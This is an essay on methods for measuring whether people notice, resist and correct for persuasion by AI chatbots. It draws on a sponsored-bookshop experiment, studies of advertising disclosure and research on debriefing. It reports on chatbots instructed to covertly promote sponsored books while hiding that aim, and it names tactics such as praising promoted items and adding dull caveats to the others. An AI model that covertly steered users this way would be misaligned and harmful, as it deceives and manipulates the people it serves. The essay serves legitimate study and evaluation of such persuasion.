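Talking to a chatbot takes more effort than reading a leaflet. A participant has to read each reply, think about the subject and type an answer, often while trying to finish a paid survey quickly. If a chatbot persuades better than a leaflet, this may be partly because people in a conversation have less attention left to notice the attempt to persuade them.

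An evaluator can test this by having some participants read a finished conversation instead of taking part in a live one. Each reader gets one participant's transcript and answers the same questions about it. Because both saw the same chatbot messages, differences in those messages can't explain any gap in recognition. The participant's personal stake in the conversation still could, as with the flattered customer, but whatever the cause, the gap measures how much less people notice when they take part in a conversation than when they read it.

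An expert who rates a transcript is a poor substitute for the participant, because the expert has time, is not also choosing a product such as headphones, and knows that the study is about manipulation. Expert ratings show which tactics the transcript contains, but not whether the participant noticed them.

The timing of the question also affects the answer. After the chat, the participant has attention to spare, and a question about the chatbot's motives prompts her to look back as an observer would. She may work out only then what it was doing and report that she noticed at the time. Or she may have been briefly suspicious during the second message and forgotten it. Asking during the chat would avoid both problems but would put her on guard for the rest of it. A reasonable compromise is to ask a random tenth of participants halfway through and exclude their final opinions from the main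 result.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem another way in their first experiment, by asking a separate group of 69 students whether each version of the question seemed designed to persuade. Ratings averaged 2.4 out of 7 for the question alone, 3.2 with the dental association and 5.9 with the trade group. This method shows how suspicious each version makes people without asking the main participants questions about persuasion, but it can't identify which of those participants were suspicious.

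### The bookshop experiment

The AI bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the fullest recent test of whether people notice a chatbot's persuasion. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly picked a fifth to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

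There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search** was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chat** was a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasive chat** was a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled chat** also pushed them, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one.
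- **Subtle chat** pushed them with instructions to avoid raising suspicion.

The four chat versions used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly between models.

Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" (The search group saw "search interface" instead.) Those who said yes then saw a list of every book recommended to them and ticked the ones the shop seemed biased towards. The detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Participants who answered no scored zero.

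| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Ticked books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. More than three quarters of those who used the persuasive version said they noticed no bias.

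Some features of the study should have made participants more alert than usual. All of them had agreed to take part in studies that might involve deception. Shortly before shopping, they had also rated how worried they were that AI might influence their decisions without their realising, and such questions can put people on guard. But little was at stake, and people may be more watchful when making a bigger decision, such as choosing a pension. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar instead of their book, nearly two thirds took the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

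The first three versions ran in January 2026 and the other two in February. Comparisons between the two sets therefore depend on the January and February participants being similar, because random assignment could balance only groups that ran at the same time.

### What people did when they learned the truth

After the survey, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points in both the persuasive and subtle versions, 5.0 in the labelled version, 3.2 in the neutral chat and 1.2 in the search version. The drop in the search version could easily be due to chance.

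The five points are measured across all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the persuasive version, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or about one in six, then swapped it for the dollar, compared with one in thirteen in the search version.

This second choice is a useful check on recognition because it doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey question. Someone who already knew everything in the debrief has no new reason to change her mind. The drop in the labelled version is therefore surprising, since those participants had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the labels which books were sponsored, but didn't connect this with the way the chatbot was arguing. Participants may also have switched because they resented learning that the experiment was about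 manipulation, or because they guessed that the researchers expected them to.

### Two ways to score zero

The detection score combines two different failures. A participant who noticed nothing scores zero, and so does one who felt strongly that the chatbot was biased but ticked the wrong books. The average score is therefore roughly

share who noticed bias × accuracy of those who noticed.

In the persuasive version, that is 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%.

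Two other hypothetical chatbots also score 18%. With the first, 20% of people notice bias, and 90% of the books they tick are sponsored. With the second, 90% of people notice bias, but only 20% of the books they tick are sponsored, which is no better than chance. Most users of the first chatbot don't know that anything is wrong, so a warning might help them. Most users of the second are already suspicious and need to know which recommendations to doubt. An evaluator who sees only the combined score can't tell which of these problems a chatbot's users have.

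Salvi and colleagues also report separately whether people noticed bias and whether they correctly located it. People mostly failed at the first step, but those who noticed bias in the persuasive version were usually right about where it was.

Even the accuracy figure is incomplete, because it counts only the books that participants ticked. Someone who saw four sponsored books and whose only tick was for one of them gets full marks. An evaluator should also report the share of sponsored books that participants ticked, to show how many they missed.

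### Why the experiment needs an honest shop

Every version of the bookshop promoted some books, so the experiment can't show how often people report bias when there is none.

The search version gives a hint. There, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they ticked were sponsored, barely more than the 20% expected from random ticking. Suppose that everyone who says yes has either truly spotted the promotion and ticks only sponsored books, or is guessing at random. If *r* is the share who truly spotted it, then

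accuracy = *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*).

For the search version this gives *r* = 0.055, so about 0.6% of all its participants would have spotted the promotion. For the persuasive version *r* is 0.75, so about 17% would have spotted it. On these assumptions, about 11% of participants in the search version and 5% to 6% in the persuasive version reported bias without having spotted the promotion. They may have been guessing, or they may have meant something else, such as too many bestsellers.

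This correction can't replace a control group, because people don't guess at random. Participants asked which book the chatbot favoured will probably tick the one it praised most. In the persuasive version that was almost always a sponsored book, so a participant who noticed nothing at the time could still give the right answer.

The best control would be a chatbot with no sponsored books that warmly recommends whichever book suits the customer best. If its descriptions were flat, participants could tell the two chatbots apart by enthusiasm alone. If 15% of participants reported bias in the control, the 22.3% who reported it in the persuasive version would be only about seven points higher, and most of them might have reported bias with the control too.

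The labelled version needs its own honest control, with the same warning but no promotion. The warning raised the share of participants reporting bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. Some of that increase may reflect better recognition, and some may come from participants who reported bias because they had just been told to expect it. Correctly ticking the promoted books is weak evidence of recognition, because each one was labelled.

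### Four ways of asking

The bookshop survey went straight to a yes-or-no question. An evaluator can learn more by starting with an open question and becoming more specific:

| Question | What a correct answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What do you think the chatbot was trying to do? | The persuasion came to mind without a hint | People leave out things they noticed but thought unimportant |
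| Did it favour any of the products? | The person thinks something was going on | The question itself raises suspicion |
| Which ones? | The suspicion has the right target | People may work it out only when asked |
| How did it try to influence you? | The person can identify the tactic | It requires a record of the tactics each person faced |

Participants shouldn't be able to go back and change an earlier answer once they have seen a later question.

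The open question will give the lowest figures. Kirmani and Zhu asked students to write down all their thoughts about the camera advertisement, and counted those that expressed suspicion. Even when the company cited its own study, students wrote about four thoughts each on average, and fewer than one was suspicious. People who write nothing about persuasion may have noticed the attempt but found the camera more interesting. Two people should code the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

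The wording of the yes-or-no question can change the answers. In the labelled version of the bookshop, 60% of people said they had noticed no bias, even though they had been shown a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books. Some must have missed or forgotten the warning. But "bias" suggests unfairness, and a customer who saw the label, liked the book and thought the recommendation fair could honestly answer no. Asking "Did it favour any of the products?" would measure what she noticed, and a separate question could measure her opinion of it.

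Identifying the tactic is the hardest task, and Salvi and colleagues did not ask participants to do it. Their analysis of the transcripts shows why it would be worth asking. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books, which is easy to notice. But the tactics most strongly linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding warnings and caveats to the other books and describing them in a dull way. These are only correlations, but a participant could notice the praise, think she had allowed for it, and not realise that the chatbot had played down the book she would have liked best.

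A list of possible tactics should therefore include caveats and omissions as well as flattery and urgency. It should also include some tactics that the chatbot didn't use with that participant. The evaluator can then score her answers as in the sorting test, by subtracting the share of unused tactics she ticked from the share of used tactics she ticked.

Researchers can also measure suspicion indirectly, without asking participants about persuasion. In their third experiment, Williams and colleagues had students sort words into good and bad as fast as they could. Undistracted students who had seen the self-interested sponsor responded to "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce" in 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 seconds for students who had seen no sponsor. A fast response suggests that suspicion is already on someone's mind, even if they wouldn't mention it. But it doesn't show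 what they are suspicious of, and differences this small are useful for comparing groups rather than labelling individuals.

Evaluators shouldn't simply compare the choices of people who noticed the attempt with those of people who didn't, because the two groups probably differed before the chat began. Noticing also doesn't show what a person did next, so evaluators need to measure that separately.

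### What concealment costs the persuader

In the bookshop study, hiding the persuasion made the chatbot less effective. The subtle chatbot got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% for the persuasive one and 26.8% for the neutral chat. Measured against the neutral chat, subtlety reduced the chatbot's influence from 34.4 points to 13.9, a loss of about 60%.

This version lost influence because it used its tactics less. Its instructions were to keep all descriptions about the same length, so it could no longer dismiss the other books in a few words. It also tied books to the customer's tastes less often. Salvi and colleagues estimate that changes in tactics account for 57% of the gap between the two versions.

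In return, the share of people who noticed bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, close to the 10.7% in the neutral chat. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to a persuader who gets caught. A company that sells subscriptions might lose a customer for years if it is caught, but a shop that customers visit only once has little reason to be subtle.

For this product, the labelled chatbot, which disclosed its sponsorship and pushed hard, did better (55.5%) than the subtle one, which hid its sponsorship and pushed gently.

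Concealment may weaken persuasion even more outside a shop. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in an eight-week field experiment on a universal basic income that covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up in ordinary use, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy. But a hidden persuader often has few chances to argue, because it would give itself away if it kept changing the subject to economic policy. A shopping chatbot has more chances, since its customers come to it for recommendations. Covert persuasion therefore seems more worrying when people are already asking the AI what to choose.

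The open conversation did much better than the covert one, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its effect. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot's behaviour the same and changed what people knew about it. In the bookshop and the eight-week study, the covert chatbot also behaved differently and used less persuasion.

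An evaluator can separate the effect of knowing a chatbot's aim from the effect of how hard it pushes by varying both independently. Half of the participants talk to a chatbot that pushes hard, and the other half talk to one that pushes gently. In each group, a randomly chosen half learn the chatbot's aim beforehand. Comparing informed and uninformed participants within each group shows how knowing the aim changes the effect of that style of persuasion. Comparing uninformed participants across the two groups shows how much influence a persuader loses by being subtle.

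## Measuring how participants resist and correct for influence

A shopper who realises that a chatbot is pushing the Model A headphones may argue with it, stop trusting it, leave, or buy the headphones anyway. To explain why one audience resists a chatbot better than another, an evaluator has to measure which of these responses people make. Adjusting one's judgment to correct for the chatbot's influence is the hardest response to measure, because people do it silently and often misjudge how much the chatbot has influenced them.

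### What people do after noticing

| Response | In the headphone conversation | Ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterarguing | She objects that noise cancelling is no use to someone who walks to work | Objections in the transcript; thoughts she lists afterwards |
| Discounting the source | She decides that a shop's chatbot would praise anything | Ratings of the chatbot's honesty and expertise |
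| Anger | She resents the flattery | Ratings of how angry or irritated she felt |
| Avoidance | She says she'll think about it, or closes the window | Vague replies, changes of subject, early exits |
| Acceptance | She knows it is a sales pitch and agrees with it | Her choice, read alongside her answers about what she noticed |
| Correction | She takes a few points off her rating to allow for the flattery | Her estimate of how far the chatbot moved her; experiments that prompt people to correct |

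An evaluator should score counterarguing, distrust and anger separately because they have different consequences. A good answer from the chatbot may persuade somebody who counterargues, but somebody who no longer trusts the chatbot will ignore good and bad answers alike. An angry shopper may reject headphones that would have suited her.

Researchers often drop participants who leave a conversation early, but for a real user, closing the window is an effective way to cope with persuasion. Evaluators should let participants stop early, ask for their final opinion anyway, and report how many stopped in each group.

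### Coding the transcript

A transcript captures some of the ways people cope with persuasion as they happen, without questions that might put them on guard. *RESPER* (2021) provides a coding scheme for conversations in which one stranger tries to persuade another, for instance to give to a charity. The scheme has seven labels for resistance: attacking the source, arguing against the content, asking for information, hesitating, appealing to personal choice, self-pity and self-assertion.

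Some of these labels are ambiguous. "How long does the battery last?" could come from a sceptic testing the chatbot or a customer nearly ready to pay. Coders should label a question as resistance only if something else in the conversation supports that reading. Before coding begins, the evaluator should remove any remarks that reveal which group a transcript came from, such as a mention of the on-screen warning.

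Raw counts of objections can mislead, because a chatbot that makes more arguments gives people more to object to. Suppose one participant objects to two of the chatbot's four arguments, and another objects to three of its twelve. The second participant has the higher count, but dividing objections by the number of arguments gives 50% for the first and 25% for the second.

Most coping probably doesn't appear in the transcript. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing their chatbot's intent halved its effect, yet fewer than one in six participants who saw the disclosure explicitly disagreed in writing. A polite conversation is therefore weak evidence that the participant accepted what the chatbot said.

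### Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose

A notice such as "This program contains product placement" can help viewers recognise advertising they would have missed, and may also help them understand that the advertising is meant to influence them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) examined these two effects separately. It combined 61 papers, covering 278,791 people, that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure.

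Disclosures increased recognition and understanding by about the same amount (correlations of 0.255 and 0.257). They also slightly lowered liking for the brand (a correlation of −0.108, or about a fifth of a standard deviation).

Eisend and colleagues then used a path model, which divides the correlations among several measures into assumed chains of cause and effect. The table shows the total effects they estimated, in standard deviations.

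| | Memory of the brand | Liking for the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.363 | −0.023 (not significant) |
| Understanding that it was meant to persuade | 0.054 (not significant) | −0.326 |

People who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better but liked it about as much as other people did. People who understood the advertising's purpose remembered the brand no better but liked it less.

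The result for recognition and liking is almost zero partly because two opposing effects offset each other. People who recognised advertising were more likely to understand its purpose, which lowered their liking (0.294 × −0.326 = −0.096). They were also more likely to remember the brand, which raised it (0.278 × 0.200 = 0.056). Several smaller effects account for the rest.

This model can also explain why disclosures have such modest effects. A disclosure increases understanding by only 0.257, so its effect on liking through understanding is about

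0.257 × −0.326 = −0.084.

A notice that conveyed the purpose better should have a larger effect. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent increased understanding more than the others (0.449 against 0.203), although the larger figure is based on only six results. This fits the chatbot experiments, in which stating the chatbot's aim had a large effect and labeling it "AI" had little.

The evidence for causation is weaker than the table suggests. Researchers randomly assigned the disclosures but could only measure who understood them. Viewers who already disliked a brand may have been more inclined to see a sales motive. Some of the correlations in the model also rest on only three or four results.

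Eisend and colleagues see the lower liking as consistent with correction, but it is equally consistent with anger or distrust. Their measure of "resistance" doesn't separate these explanations because it combines scepticism, critical thinking and feelings of deception. People who scored higher on resistance also remembered the brand better, so an evaluator shouldn't take good memory of a chatbot's message as a sign that it persuaded anyone.

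### Whose resistance a disclosure increases

The averages combine adults and minors, who responded differently. Among adults, disclosures raised recognition of advertising (0.300) and lowered liking for the brand (−0.126). Among children and adolescents, they barely affected recognition (0.019), and the correlation with liking was slightly positive (0.067). The figures for minors come from only ten results for recognition and eight for liking, but the direction makes sense, since people can't resist an attempt they haven't recognised. An evaluator who finds that a notice protects adults from a chatbot shouldn't assume that it also protects minors.

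Disclosures also reduced liking by a smaller amount in more recent studies. Eisend and colleagues had suggested that people might get used to them. If so, notices about AI may also become less effective over the years.

Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi reviewed research on persuasion knowledge more generally in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021). In most studies, people who used persuasion knowledge coped more actively and had a lower opinion of what the marketer had done, but the findings varied considerably.

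Some of that variation may come from how much practice people have had. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022), a separate analysis of 162 data sets, found that persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a point and then fell. So more exposure to persuasion doesn't always leave an audience better prepared.

### People correct for the influence they think they felt

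Suppose that a shopper notices the chatbot's flattery and wants to give the headphones a fair rating anyway. She can't observe how much the flattery changed her opinion, so she has to estimate it. This is the central idea of the flexible correction model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener. As Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, set it out, people correct only if they

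- are motivated and able to look for possible biases
- find one
- have a theory about its direction and size
- are motivated and able to adjust for it

The theory may be wrong. If the shopper removes exactly the influence she thinks she felt, then

final rating = uninfluenced rating + actual influence − perceived influence.

Say that she would have rated the headphones 50 out of 100 without the chatbot, and that its flattery pushed her up to 60. Her final rating depends on what she believes the flattery did:

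| Her theory | Her adjustment | Final rating | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raised my rating by 10 | −10 | 50 | 0 |
| It raised my rating by 4 | −4 | 56 | +6 (too little correction) |
| It raised my rating by 18 | −18 | 42 | −8 (too much correction) |
| It annoyed me and lowered my rating by 5 | +5 | 65 | +15 (wrong direction) |

In the last case, she tries to be fair to the headphones but ends up further from her own opinion than if she had done nothing. All ten points count as distortion in this example. If the chatbot had also told her something true and useful about the headphones, she would have good reason to keep part of the change.

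A 1994 review quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) reported that making people aware of a bias removed it in some studies, led people to adjust too little or too much in others, and sometimes changed nothing.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example of too little correction. Selectively repeating information pushed people's ratings of the options up or down. The resulting bias score averaged 28 among people who received no warning. For people warned that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests, the reported averages imply a score of about 9, so the warning removed most but not all of the bias.

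*Overcorrection* describes an example of people correcting too much, in a comparison of two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, and one also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. People rated that candidate higher, even though the remaining evidence was the same for both.

Petty and colleagues also report unpublished data that show people acting on their own theories of what biases them. Participants heard a persuasive message through static and were then told to correct for bias. The more they believed that noise makes listeners judge messages harshly, the more favourably they rated the message.

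### Correcting for a disliked speaker

The two main experiments by Petty and colleagues show what happens when people correct for an influence that isn't there. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams. The speaker had worked at the rival University of Michigan. In an interview, he either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's. Just before giving their opinions of the exams, some students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

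In the first experiment, with 120 students, the likable speaker was more persuasive without the instruction but slightly less persuasive with it. Most of the change came from students who had read the insulting interview and, when given the instruction, made allowances for their dislike of the speaker. The strength of his arguments mattered just as much with the instruction as without it, so these students had corrected for their dislike without examining the arguments more closely.

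In the second experiment, some students had little reason to think hard about the speech because the exams were ten years away, and they had to remember a seven-digit number. Without the instruction, these students rated the exams 12.1 on average after the likable speaker and 6.0 after the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to 16. Students who expected the exams the following year read more carefully, and their ratings were almost the same for both speakers (9.0 and 8.4).

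The careful readers had little bias to remove, but the instruction changed their answers too, making the disliked speaker more persuasive than the liked one. There were only about seven students per group, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the result suggests a problem for evaluators, because a warning can distort the judgement of people who had little bias to correct.

The students also rated how hard they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Those given no instruction still averaged 6.9 out of 11, although his likability clearly influenced the less attentive among them. An evaluator who asks people only whether they tried not to be influenced won't learn whether they succeeded.

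Halfway through this experiment, Michigan's football team beat previously undefeated Ohio State. Petty and colleagues analysed the sessions after the game separately. In those sessions, students reported trying much less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9, down from 7.5), and the instruction no longer had any effect. The students could presumably still see the bias but had stopped wanting to correct it. People who feel strongly about AI companies might behave the same way.

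### Measuring correction directly

After the final opinion question, evaluators can ask participants how far they think the chatbot moved them and in which direction. Comparing the average answer with the measured effect shows whether an audience tends to underestimate the chatbot's influence. However, a person's answer may not describe what she did. Petty and colleagues point out that people can have a theory of bias without being able to report how they used it.

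Researchers can get evidence that doesn't depend on such reports by instructing a random half of participants, just before the final question, to correct for any influence. If the instruction lowers ratings of the promoted headphones by six points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, participants believed that the chatbot had raised their ratings and had not yet fully corrected for this. If the instruction changes nothing, they may have already corrected, seen no influence, or not cared.

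The wording of the instruction can help separate some of these explanations. In the three studies of *The smell of bias*, with 333 students, researchers told some people outright that something was biasing them and that they should correct for it. These people corrected in every condition. Others were told to correct only if they felt there might be an influence, and they did so only when its source was obvious. An evaluator could use both instructions. If only the blunt one changes ratings, participants are willing to correct but haven't noticed anything to correct for.

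### Disclosing before or after the conversation

In *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013), Margaret Campbell, Gina Mohr and Peeter Verlegh tested how instructions and disclosures affect people's responses to hidden advertising. Subtle product placements made people more likely to recall a brand and more favourable towards it. In the first of three experiments, people told to avoid influence corrected both their opinions and their reports of which brands they recalled.

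The other two experiments used only a disclosure of sponsorship, and its timing mattered. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers’ memories and brand attitudes* (2013) describes one of the studies, in which people watched a sitcom that briefly showed a breakfast cereal. Afterwards they named the first cereals that came to mind.

| | Named the cereal more often than people who hadn't seen it | Liked it more |
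|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Yes, more than three times as often | Yes |
| Disclosure before the programme | No | Yes |
| Disclosure after the programme | No | No |

The early disclosure changed what people said they remembered but did not reduce their higher opinion of the cereal. A plausible reason is that these viewers had nothing to correct when they read it, and had gone back to enjoying the programme by the time the cereal appeared. Viewers who got the later notice saw it just before they gave their opinions.

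Eisend and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. The correlation between disclosure and liking was −0.348 for disclosures after the content (roughly three quarters of a standard deviation) and −0.048 for all others (roughly a tenth). These figures come from different studies, which may have differed in more than timing, and only 17 of the 89 results concerned late disclosures. Late disclosures had no clear effect on people's intention to buy. Some participants may have taken a notice just before the question as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

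A notice may work better before a chatbot conversation than before a sitcom, as it did for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, because a banner can keep reminding people of the notice and people can argue with the chatbot.

When to disclose therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To predict how a notice will affect a product's users, the evaluator should show it when those users would see it, usually at the start. To find out whether people can undo an influence once they know about it, the evaluator should show the notice after the conversation and before the final opinion question. With enough participants, the evaluator can randomly assign people to either timing or to no notice. A control group that doesn't have the persuasive conversation should also see the late notice, because the notice might lower ratings even when there is no influence to remove.

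### An average of zero can hide two effects

Suppose a chatbot moves everybody's opinion up by eight points. Half of the participants don't notice and stay there. The other half notice, believe that it moved them by sixteen points, and subtract sixteen. They end up eight points *below* where they started. The average change is

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0.

A report that the chatbot had no effect would be wrong about every participant. It would also be misleading about a less suspicious audience, in which most people would move up by eight points.

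The spread of the answers provides a clue. If changes of opinion in the control group have a standard deviation of 15 points, those in the chatbot group should have a standard deviation of about

√(15² + 8²) = 17 points.

That difference is small enough to miss in a modest sample, and it could have other causes, such as some people finding the arguments convincing and others finding them silly. Telling a random half of participants the chatbot's aim gives better evidence. If the uninformed participants move toward the chatbot's position and the informed ones move away from it, the zero was the result of persuasion and overcorrection cancelling out.

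A measured change of zero can also result from two opposing effects within one person. The chatbot's argument may have shifted a participant's opinion, and she may have corrected for it by the same amount. Her opinion could still change later if she forgets why she made the correction.

### Why to measure twice

Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion a sleeper effect. It can occur when people remember a message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. A shopper who discounts a claim today because it came from a sponsored chatbot may remember next month only that Model A is supposed to have the best sound. Ordinary forgetting weakens the message itself, which reduces persuasion. A single measurement straight after the conversation can't show whether persuasion will later rise or fall.

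Boerman, Tessitore and Müller (2021), in *Long-term effects of brand placement disclosure on persuasion knowledge and brand responses*, looked for a sleeper effect. They showed 208 people a five-minute clip from the comedy *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend* that featured LUNA snack bars. About half saw a six-second notice that the programme contained advertising for the bars. Some participants answered questions immediately and again two to three weeks later, while others answered only at the later time.

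The notice raised recognition of the advertising at both times. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the clip contained advertising was initially 5.8 with the notice and 4.0 without it. Among people who were asked only weeks later, it was 4.4 with the notice and 2.7 without it. Fewer people remembered the notice itself after the delay (43%, compared with 71% initially).

But the notice didn't change how much people liked the brand, even immediately. There was no initial resistance, so the experiment couldn't show whether resistance wears off. It does support Eisend and colleagues' finding that recognising advertising isn't enough to make people like a brand less.

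The feature of this design most worth copying is that some groups answered only the later questionnaire. The first questionnaire named the brand and drew attention to the advertising, so it could easily have affected answers to the second. The reported percentages imply that 94% of people who had answered the first questionnaire recognised the brand weeks later, compared with 47% of those who hadn't. An evaluator who gave everyone both questionnaires would have badly overestimated how well people remembered the brand.

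For a chatbot, the evaluator should likewise measure some participants twice and others only at the end, with a control group for each. The delay before the final measurement should depend on when people would make the decision. A day might be enough for buying headphones, but the effect of a political message matters on election day. Boerman and colleagues paid people only after they had completed both parts, and just 8.4% dropped out.

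### Debriefing as a correction

Participants who learn the truth in a debriefing then have to correct for the earlier influence, and they can misjudge its size, as the shopper did.

*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* warns that there is little evidence on whether debriefings undo the harm they are meant to address. The meta-analysis *Debunking*, which covers misinformation in general, gives reason for concern. It combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. Even after a correction, people who had seen misinformation remained 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations away from people who hadn't. The original effects were 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, so roughly a quarter to a half of the influence remained.

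More of the misinformation's effect persisted after correction when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. This is especially relevant to chatbots, because they can prompt people to produce such reasons. A leaflet can state that Model A headphones are good for commuting, but a chatbot can ask a user what she would enjoy about a quieter journey and let her write the argument herself. If researchers then correct a false claim about the headphones during debriefing, she still has her own reasons for wanting them.

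Two studies of false memories are more encouraging. In *Debriefing works*, people who had seen fake news stories received a detailed debriefing, and a week later fewer of them believed or remembered the stories. People no longer believed most of the memories that persisted. In *Unringing the bell*, very few participants still held a false memory or belief three days after the debriefing, although only 101 of the original 123 answered the follow-up.

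A false memory may be easier to give up than an opinion. Someone who learns that a news story was invented can reject that story, but a participant who has exchanged ten messages with a persuasive chatbot may not know which parts of her opinion came from it. A good debriefing should therefore name the chatbot's tactics and correct each false claim. The APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* advises that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong.

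People can also overcorrect for influence. In *Processing political misinformation*, people read statements attributed to Donald Trump, followed by explanations of whether they were true. A week later, Republicans had become too ready to think his true statements false, and Democrats too ready to think his false ones true. The researchers interpret this as both groups allowing too much for their own bias. Similarly, a participant who leaves a chatbot study refusing to believe anything about the headphones it promoted has not returned to her original opinion.

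The evaluator can check whether the debriefing removed the chatbot's influence by asking for participants' opinions again afterward and comparing them with the control group's. If the control group averages 50 and the chatbot group averages 60 before the debriefing and 53 after it, three of the ten points of influence remain. An average of 50 after the debriefing would suggest that it worked but wouldn't prove it, because some participants may have corrected too little and others too much. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* reports that people's response to corrections was linked to their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but not to how much they enjoy thinking. A debriefing that works for most participants may therefore not work for others.

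Debriefing also conflicts with measuring how long a chatbot's influence lasts, because evaluators have to postpone it until the second measurement, leaving participants misled in the meantime. That may be acceptable for an invented brand of headphones that nobody can buy. If the chatbot has made false claims about a medicine or a real investment, participants should learn the truth before they leave, and the follow-up can then measure only the influence that remains after the correction.

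## Telling better judgement from general distrust

A participant who resists a chatbot after a warning or a lesson may have become better at spotting manipulation, or may have stopped believing chatbots altogether. Suppose a chatbot uses a false deadline to sell headphones to 60% of untrained shoppers but only 40% of trained ones. The training seems to have helped shoppers resist the false deadline. But if the trained shoppers also ignore an honest chatbot that points out a cheaper pair with the same sound, the training has cost them money, and the experiment didn't measure that loss.

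Discernment means accepting sound advice while rejecting manipulative advice. An experiment must include both kinds to measure it, but many of the experiments described so far include only one. For example, disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence in a study where almost all of its claims were accurate.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory was first applied to problems such as reading a radar screen, where an operator has to decide whether each blip is an aircraft or noise. An operator can avoid missing any aircraft by reporting every blip, or avoid false alarms by reporting nothing, without being able to tell aircraft from noise. The theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells the two apart, from the threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes.

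The same idea works for advice. Each piece of advice leaves a person with an impression of how trustworthy it is, and she accepts it if the impression is above her threshold. Sound advice makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an evaluator can calculate it from two acceptance rates:

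*d′* = z(share of sound advice accepted) − z(share of manipulative advice accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.25 for 40%.

Take a group that accepts 80% of sound advice and 60% of manipulative advice, and two ways of training it:

| | Sound advice accepted | Manipulative advice accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold |
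|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Training A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Training B | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

(The threshold is minus the average of the two z values. Zero lies halfway between the two kinds of advice, and a negative number means that people accept advice readily.)

Both trainings cut acceptance of manipulative advice by 20 points, so they would look equally good in an experiment that used only manipulative advice. But only training B improved people's judgement. Training A mostly raised their threshold for accepting advice, and left them slightly worse at telling manipulative advice from non-manipulative advice.

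A simpler score is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is 20 points before training, 20 after training A and 40 after training B. This score doesn't assume bell curves, but it can mislead when people accept nearly everything. A group that accepts 98% of sound advice and 90% of manipulative advice has a difference of only 8 points, yet its *d′* of 0.77 is better than the untrained group's. Evaluators should publish both acceptance rates so that readers can calculate either score.

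Calculating *d′* for one person is also difficult, because z is infinite at acceptance rates of 0% and 100%. A common solution is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection for each type of advice, so that someone who accepts all ten pieces of sound advice is scored as accepting 10.5 out of 11.

### When general distrust is worth its cost

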